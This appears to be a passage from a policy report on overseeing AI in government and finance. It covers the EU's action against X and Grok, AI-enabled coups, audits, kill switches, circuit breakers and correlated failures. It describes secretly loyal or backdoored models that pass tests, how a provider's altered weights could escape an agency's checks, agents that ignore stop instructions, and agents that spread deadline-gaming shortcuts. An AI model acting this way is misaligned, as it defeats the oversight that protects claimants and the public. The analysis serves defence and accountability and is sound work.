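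The European Commission addressed its X decision to three companies and to Musk personally, as their controlling shareholder (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). But the fine was lower than expected and did not take into account the revenues of Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). It also came two years after the Commission opened its investigation, whereas an engineer can change a ranking in minutes.

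The breach involving researchers may matter most in the long run. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that researchers could no longer obtain X's data independently, and that X's access procedure was full of obstacles. Outsiders can detect a skewed ranking only by comparing what many users see, and X's restrictions made that comparison harder.

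Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that users got Grok to undress and sexualise people in real photographs in late 2025 and early 2026, and that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were sexual abuse images of children. X had not mentioned Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and in one it had rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. An independent auditor who relied on X's own list of systems might have missed the omission.

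In September 2025 the Commission requested information about Grok's antisemitic posts, according to SigmaLive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether X had assessed Grok's risks before launching it. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reports that the Commission also extended its older investigation to X's new ranking system, which is based on Grok. Almost a year later the Commission had still not reached a decision.

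A regulator with power over information also needs checking. The X fine concerned badges, advertising records and data access, not opinions that X had to remove, so it is poor evidence for some American politicians' claim that the DSA is censorship. But the Commission made this difficult to verify by not publishing the decision, the EU's first of this kind. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that when a civil-society group asked why, the Commission replied that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. The public was able to read the decision because a US congressional committee opposed to the law obtained it and released it in January.

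### Rulers who need fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that control of AI could let a small group seize a country. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. AI systems will become able to do most of what these people do.
3. A few people will be able to make such systems loyal to themselves, or keep the most capable ones for their own use.
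4. Nobody else will notice and stop them in time.

The loyalty could be open, as when a head of state orders military AI to obey the head of state rather than the law. It could also be secret, since a company's leaders might train a model to behave normally in every test and serve them only when it matters. Governments and armies could then buy the model without knowing about its loyalty. If AI systems help to build their successors, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to them. O'Keefe and colleagues start from the same first premise when they argue that AI systems should refuse unlawful orders.

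The first two premises already partly apply in a benefits office. Suppose an unlawful order requires 40 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one will expose it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If three technicians can carry out the order by changing a learned system, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Real officials influence one another, so fear may keep a whole office silent, or one refusal may encourage others. Still, automation can remove much of the check that officials provide long before an AI system could run an army.

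*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) supports this more modest version. It compared AI systems under different types of government and found recurring features that help authoritarian rule, such as centralised personal data and gaps in oversight. These features also appeared in democracies and did not require especially advanced or accurate AI.

The risk of an outright coup is much more speculative. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* takes the danger seriously but lists several reasons power could stay distributed. AI may not become capable enough, the leading developer may not get far ahead of the others, and existing institutions may respond. Most powerful people would also lose if a small group took over, so they have a reason to prevent it.

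Another objection is that rulers couldn't trust the machines. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents feel no loyalty and can't be imprisoned, and the workers they replace will be idle and angry. This is plausible while developers can't reliably control their models. But better methods of training models to follow the law could also train them to follow one person, so progress on safety weakens the objection. The argument also concerns the long run, and a plotter might need the machines to obey for only a few days.

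The fourth premise has the least support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself show that people would be permanently disempowered, and that anyone who predicts this must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Courts, rival companies, other countries and parts of the army would all have to fail at roughly the same time. Davidson and colleagues show how AI could weaken each of these. That is a reason to strengthen them now, but it is not a forecast that they will collapse.

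Some people would accept more concentration in exchange for safety, because a single AI developer would have no competitors to race against. 80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless. It also concedes that countermeasures can backfire, because government oversight that stops a company from seizing power may make it easier for officials to seize it. An office that inspects AI systems should therefore not be able to alter them.

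### The checks and their weak points

The simplest check is software the agency already has, which blocks new instructions until two officials approve them with separate electronic signatures. This check fails if both officials answer to the same boss, if a technician can bypass the software, or if staff use an emergency override every week.

A fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a text, makes a bypass easier to detect because changing even a comma produces a different code. The program that loads the instructions sends their fingerprint to an outside auditor every hour, and the auditor compares it with the fingerprint of the approved text. This would have exposed a difference between the prompts xAI published and those it used, if xAI didn't also control the program sending the fingerprints. Fingerprinting doesn't help with weights on the provider's own computers, where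 the agency has to rely on the provider.

A public register lists which systems exist and who is responsible for them. Germany's AI marketplace for public authorities listed 265 systems in March 2026, according to Huck. But an agency can leave a system off a register, as X left Grok out of its risk reports. Even an accurate entry from March doesn't show what the system is doing in June. Parliament could make decisions by unregistered systems open to challenge, which would give agencies a reason to keep the register complete.

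Audit offices can inspect the systems a government uses, but they need a budget that the minister can't cut. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government used, and six failed its basic requirements. Finding hidden loyalties requires deeper access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. This was one exercise with one model, but an audit office with only an ordinary customer's access will probably miss a well-hidden aim.

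Contracts can give them that access. A contract can fix the model version and require the provider to disclose every instruction it adds. A small agency may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, and it can't enforce them against a breach it never discovers. But the agency stays responsible for a system it buys, a principle Sill (2026) also defends in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*. That responsibility at least gives it a reason to care about the contract.

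British financial regulators require banks to record which senior manager is responsible for each main activity. If a bank breaks the rules, the regulators can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Public agencies rarely have an equivalent rule. Such a rule works badly if the named manager has no power over the AI system, or can escape blame by avoiding unwelcome information. The manager's recorded duties should therefore include knowing who can change the system and reading the auditor's reports.

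Courts can order an agency to hand over its instructions and can cancel unlawful decisions. But they act only when somebody sues, and a claimant from one of the three towns would see only their own refusal, which would look ordinary. Such a case may have to start with a whistleblower. A 2019 EU directive protects people, including contractors' staff, who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. Social security is not one of them, although some countries' own laws go further. Automation leaves fewer people who know enough to report wrongdoing, so the law should protect the provider's engineers and let them report directly to the audit office.

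### The benefits agency's list of approvals

At the invented benefits agency, the chief legal officer has a fixed term and the minister can't dismiss them. The auditor works for Parliament.

| Change | Who must agree | Who can find out if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that affect decisions | Head of benefit rules and chief legal officer | The auditor, from the fingerprint |
| New version of the model | The manager responsible for the system and chief legal officer, after the comparison tests | The auditor, from the version in each decision record |
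| Weights altered under the same version name | Nobody may approve this | The auditor, at the provider's premises, or the provider's own staff |
| A new source of data | Head of benefit rules and data-protection officer | Claimants, from the evidence listed in their letters |
| Payment caps or approved recipients | Head of finance and chief legal officer | The bank, from its own records |
| Emergency suspension of a rule | One duty official, with the chief legal officer confirming within a day | The auditor, from an automatic notice |

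Suppose the adviser now persuades a technician to add the sentence about the three towns. The software will not load it, because neither official has signed. The adviser could instead describe the towns as a fraud risk and ask both officials to sign. This route is the most dangerous because the agency keeps secret the signals it uses to select fraud checks, so claimants' groups would never see the sentence. The auditor does see those signals and should ask for the evidence behind each one.

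An alteration by the provider would be harder to find. Suppose the three towns send 2% of all claims, the system normally grants 80% of the towns' claims, and the altered model refuses one in ten of those it should grant. The agency's test on 2,000 stored claims includes about 40 from the towns. The answers to roughly three of these would change, and nobody could distinguish them from the 60 or so answers that change anyway on a rerun. The officials' daily sample would include one such refusal about every two days, and each would look like an isolated mistake.

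The auditor can find the pattern by counting the refusals in each town. In a month, the towns send 6,000 claims and would normally get about 1,200 refusals, with a standard deviation of about 31. The altered model would add 480 refusals. The agency should publish these counts every month, so that a journalist or an opposition politician could spot the increase even if the auditor was persuaded to ignore it.

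Counting would not reveal a model that behaves properly until a particular date or phrase triggers its hidden loyalty. Inspecting the weights might, but auditors can't yet rely on it. The agency can reduce this risk by always having a second provider's system decide 5% of claims. If the main system suddenly began to treat the three towns differently, the agency could compare its decisions with the second system's 500 a day, and would already have a working replacement.

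## Stopping the system and containing failures across institutions

If the auditor found that the benefits system was wrongly refusing claims from the three towns, the agency would have to stop the system the same day, while new claims kept arriving at 10,000 a day. Knight Capital's staff tried to repair their software while it was still trading, and increased the losses. The agency therefore needs a halt procedure that its staff have rehearsed.

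The Bank of England and the FCA run a consortium with banks and technology firms, and one of its workshops has suggested how a firm could respond to an AI failure. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), the firm would identify the type of failure, detect how it shows up, find the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply controls it had defined in advance. When losses grow by the minute, the firm should apply the controls before diagnosing the failure.

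### Ordering a halt

Some halts should be automatic. The agency's circuit breakers stop the payment agent when it reaches its hourly cap. They stop the claims system when the fingerprint of its instructions doesn't match that of the approved text, or when it refuses more than a set number of claims in a day. Other failures first appear as a caseworker's suspicion or a run of odd phone calls, so staff also need a kill switch that stops the system at once.

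The switch has to work without the system's cooperation. The bank cancels the payment agent's key, and the software that sends letters stops accepting the claims system's decisions. A message telling the agent to stop would be unreliable because the agent could follow its other instructions instead.

Any duty official should be able to halt the system without asking a manager, and shouldn't be penalized for a mistaken halt made in good faith. But a minister could also deliberately hurt claimants by halting the system and leaving it off. Every halt should therefore start a fallback that keeps payments going and automatically notify the auditor. If a halt lasts more than a day, the chief legal officer should publish the reasons.

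### Unfinished acts and past decisions

When the system stops at 11 a.m., it will leave work at several stages.

| Stage when the halt comes | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Claim received but not decided | Passes it to the fallback, with people who have no other income first |
| Refusal decided but not sent | Holds the letter until an official has decided the claim |
| Payment ordered but not settled | Holds it briefly, then releases it if it matches an award the fault can't have affected |
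| Payment sent | Leaves it alone and corrects any mistake later, with notice |
| Task half done, such as a change of bank account | Restores the old details and checks with the claimant |

Half-done tasks are a particular problem with agents because they work in several steps. If an agent is stopped after deleting a claimant's old account number but before saving the new one, nobody can pay that person. Each step needs a serial number so that the restarted agent doesn't repeat a finished payment or skip an unfinished one.

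The agency then has to find the decisions the fault has affected since it began, including those made before anyone noticed it. Officials can replay stored claims from earlier and earlier dates until the fault disappears, then search the decision records for every later claim that used the same model version, rule or data source.

A fault might wrongly refuse 100 people a day, too few to trip the circuit breaker, and go undiscovered until the tenth day. If the system normally refuses 2,000 claims a day, it will have refused 21,000 by then, 1,000 of them because of the fault. It would take 500 officials about two days to decide all 21,000 again, but the halt has also left those officials with 10,000 new claims a day, which is all they can handle. The agency should begin with people who lost an allowance they were already living on, and pay them provisionally until it has checked their claims.

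### What the agency must show before a restart

Managers will want the system back within hours, because the queue is growing. The agency should therefore fix the conditions for a restart in advance:

- Staff can reproduce the fault on stored claims and explain it, and the repaired system handles those claims correctly over several reruns.
- The repaired system passes the usual comparison on other stored claims, because a repair can break something else.
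- Officials have listed the affected decisions and started to correct them.
- Somebody who neither built nor repaired the system has checked this evidence, and the responsible manager and the chief legal officer have both signed.

The system then returns at an earlier stage of its original schedule. Sometimes nobody will find out why a learned system failed. In that case, it could still return as a recommender, but it shouldn't regain its authority to decide just because the fault has stopped appearing.

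### How sound systems fail together

Systems at different institutions can pass every test and still fail on the same day because they share a dependency. If the benefits agency, the housing office and the tax office all use one model, the shared errors calculated earlier extend across all three. A family that the model misjudges could lose its allowance, rent support and tax credit together. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern in November about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data.

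Using different models doesn't remove the problem if they share data or other software. A wrong figure in a tax database reaches every agency that looks it up. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects advances in AI to force financial firms to update their software more often, so such updates will probably become more common. Members of the consortium also warned in February that failures could be correlated within and between firms even where the underlying models differ, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

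The consortium distinguishes fast contagion from slow. An outage at a provider can spread within minutes and everybody notices, while correlated errors may spread gradually and become apparent only when someone compares firms. Institutions therefore need to tell one another when they halt a system. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Public agencies that share a model or database need a similar duty, or the housing office may keep using a model that the benefits agency stopped using a week earlier.

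### The flash crash of 2010

Systems can also fail together by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the sequence in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

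At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to resell them. Few other buyers were left, so these programs mostly traded with one another. That raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

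At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in these futures for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price steadied and then rose. The pause probably worked because it interrupted the loop between volume and selling.

It didn't prevent trouble in individual shares. Many firms' systems had stopped trading when they detected extreme prices, which was prudent for each firm but removed buyers that the market needed. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Since then, US regulators have introduced limits on sudden price moves in single shares and tightened the market-wide halts, which now start when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020.

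The exchange disputed the regulators' emphasis on one large seller at the time. In 2016, a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel. American prosecutors had said his trading contributed to the crash. The feedback among the programs matters on either account because it turned selling pressure into a collapse.

Firms that replace the fixed-rule programs of 2010 with learned systems may keep the same feedback. Ten funds might each use a different model, but have risk managers who make the first fund sell when prices have fallen by 5%, the second at 6%, and so on up to 14%. If each sale lowers the price by one more percentage point, a 5% fall makes the first fund sell, which triggers the second, and so on until the fall reaches 15%. Using different models would not prevent this, because each sale pushes the price to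 the next fund's risk limit.

### The Bank of England's position

In the June speech, Breeden argued that regulators should ask whether the whole financial system can observe and contain AI agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. Agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could amplify market swings, especially if their objectives drift. Since people can't realistically approve every action, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown.

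In September, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged that interconnected weaknesses had become more likely to cause harm, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*. It also noted that new models had got better at completing complex tasks without human direction, according to The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. In an article published the same day, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for rigorous testing before and after deployment to ensure people can intervene effectively. He thought formal regulation might follow but was the wrong place to start.

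By November, recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents, the committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It added that shared technologies and providers were making the financial system more interconnected. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks firms still make little use of agents in the most important financial functions, and wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The committee warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster than firms and regulators can respond, even if each agent does what its owner intended.

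The Bank has described the danger more precisely than the remedy. To halt only AI trading across a market, exchanges would need to know which orders come from AI agents. A halt triggered by prices works regardless of who is trading, so it is the better model for exchanges. Bank deposits are harder to protect. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank manually tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023. A bank that pauses withdrawals may convince its remaining customers that it has failed, so a circuit breaker for deposits could cause the run it was meant to stop.

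The Bank hopes to learn more from Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will put language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will study how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The BIS announced the project in June 2026 and has not yet published results.

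The nearest published evidence comes from simulations of investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues) compared language models with Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error, which stood in for trading algorithms. All the Q-learning investors withdrew together, even when the fund was sound. The language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but behaved unpredictably when its condition was middling. Language models may therefore be less prone to needless withdrawals than the older algorithms, but a simplified game with one fund can't show how they would behave in a real market.

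### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Inside one institution, agents that share a workspace may also copy one another's shortcuts. If one agent at the benefits agency finds that asking for an unnecessary document pauses the deadline for deciding a claim, others that read its notes may do the same. Halting only the first agent would then not be enough, so the agency should stop every agent that saw its work and restart them without the notes and memories they shared.

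Such copying is probably less likely between institutions, because one bank's agents seldom see another's working notes or learn whether a supervisor there accepted a shortcut. They might still learn from public trades, or from a supplier that passes lessons from one customer's agents to another's. The supplier risk is a good reason for contracts to forbid suppliers from pooling agents' memories across customers.

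### When the provider disappears

An agency may also have to stop its system because the provider has withdrawn the model. Kozachek and Srivastava lost Claude Sonnet 4 this way midway through their experiments and moved to a newer model, but a benefits agency would have to test the replacement first. According to EIN Presswire, consortium members noted in February that firms may have little control over their suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice. A provider could also go out of business, or its government could order it to stop serving foreign customers.

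Suppose the model is unavailable for 20 days, during which the benefits agency receives 200,000 claims. If the agency had kept only 60 of its 500 officials, they could decide 1,200 claims a day, and 176,000 claims would still be undecided when the model returned. A manager who expects that backlog will look for reasons not to press the kill switch, so the agency would have lost much of its power to stop the system even though the switch still worked.

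Hiring people during the crisis would not solve this, because new officials need training and the remaining ones may have spent years checking a machine's decisions without making any themselves. Technical skills are also scarce. Members of the Bank's consortium noted strong demand for people who can govern and oversee AI systems, and few alternative suppliers of models and computing power.

Since 2024, British regulators have been able to oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, once the Treasury designates them. By April 2026 the Treasury had designated none, as Breeden (2026) acknowledged in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. A Treasury minister expected the first decisions later that year, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. Such oversight could make a supplier more reliable, but it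 wouldn't help against an order from a foreign government.

### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retained staff | Unusual claims, whichever provider has failed | Costs a lot every year, and people lose practice |
| A second provider's model | Full volume within hours | May share the first model's mistakes, data centre or government |
| Simple rules in ordinary software | Continuing last month's payments | New claims and changed circumstances |
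| Paper procedures | Emergency payments when computers are down | Slow, with more clerical errors and fraud |

A second American provider offers only limited protection, because both providers are subject to the same government. When a popular model becomes unavailable, its other customers will want the same replacement, so the agency's contract with the backup provider has to reserve enough capacity to process all of the agency's claims.

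Simple rules can greatly reduce the number of claims officials must decide when an AI system is stopped. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 daily claims are renewals from people who already receive the allowance. Ordinary software can continue their payments at last month's amount for up to 60 days. If 2% no longer qualify, the agency mistakenly pays 140 people an average of $600 each, or $84,000 for each day's claims. The other 3,000 claims a day require 150 officials. With only 60 officials, the backlog after 20 days would be 36,000 claims, compared with 176,000 if officials also had to decide the renewals.

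The agency should therefore combine this rule with about 150 officials who can decide claims unaided, and use the second provider if an outage lasts for weeks. It should keep paper forms and a small emergency fund in case the network fails. Once a quarter, it should switch the system off for a day and use the fallback to handle real claims. For important financial firms, Breeden has suggested that regulators consider stronger fallbacks, such as completely separate backup systems or arrangements for one firm to take over another's basic functions. The benefits agency could make a similar arrangement with the tax office, which already knows how to pay people.

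### The cost of halting too readily

A needless halt harms people too. Some claimants will miss their rent while the agency investigates a fault that doesn't exist, and staff who see several false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Automatic halts also caused trouble in China's stock market in January 2016. New circuit breakers paused trading when an index of large companies fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. They closed it twice in the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour. As prices neared a limit, investors apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. The regulator suspended the scheme within a week.

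The benefits agency can choose its threshold by adding up the costs of both mistakes. Its system normally refuses about 2,000 claims a day, and suppose its records show a standard deviation of 100. A typical fault adds 400 wrong refusals a day, happens once a year, and costs claimants $500 for each refusal, or $200,000 a day. A false halt costs $100,000, mostly from mistaken renewals. The yearly cost of a threshold is then

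(false halts × $100,000) + (days before the fault is caught × $200,000)

If the daily count follows a normal distribution, the results are as follows.

| Halt when refusals exceed | False halts a year | Average days a fault runs | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 8.3 | 1.0 | $1,040,000 |
| 2,300 | 0.5 | 1.2 | $290,000 |
| 2,400 | 0.01 | 2.0 | $400,000 |
| 2,500 | Almost none | 6.3 | $1,260,000 |

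The cheapest of these thresholds is 2,300. But if such faults happened only once in ten years, a threshold of 2,400 would cost less, about $41,000 a year compared with $73,000. At first the agency won't know how often they happen, so it should start with the lower threshold and reconsider as it gathers evidence. It also has to allow for ordinary peaks, such as the end of seasonal work, or the breaker will trip every autumn.

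The agency can improve on this by halting only part of the system. If high refusals lead it to hold only that day's refusal letters, awards continue and a false alarm might cost $5,000 in staff time. The best threshold then falls to about 2,250. The agency can keep a higher threshold for stopping the whole system and a separate one for payments, where a sudden loss may be impossible to recover. Since a well-set breaker may not trip for years, staff should occasionally test it with false counts.
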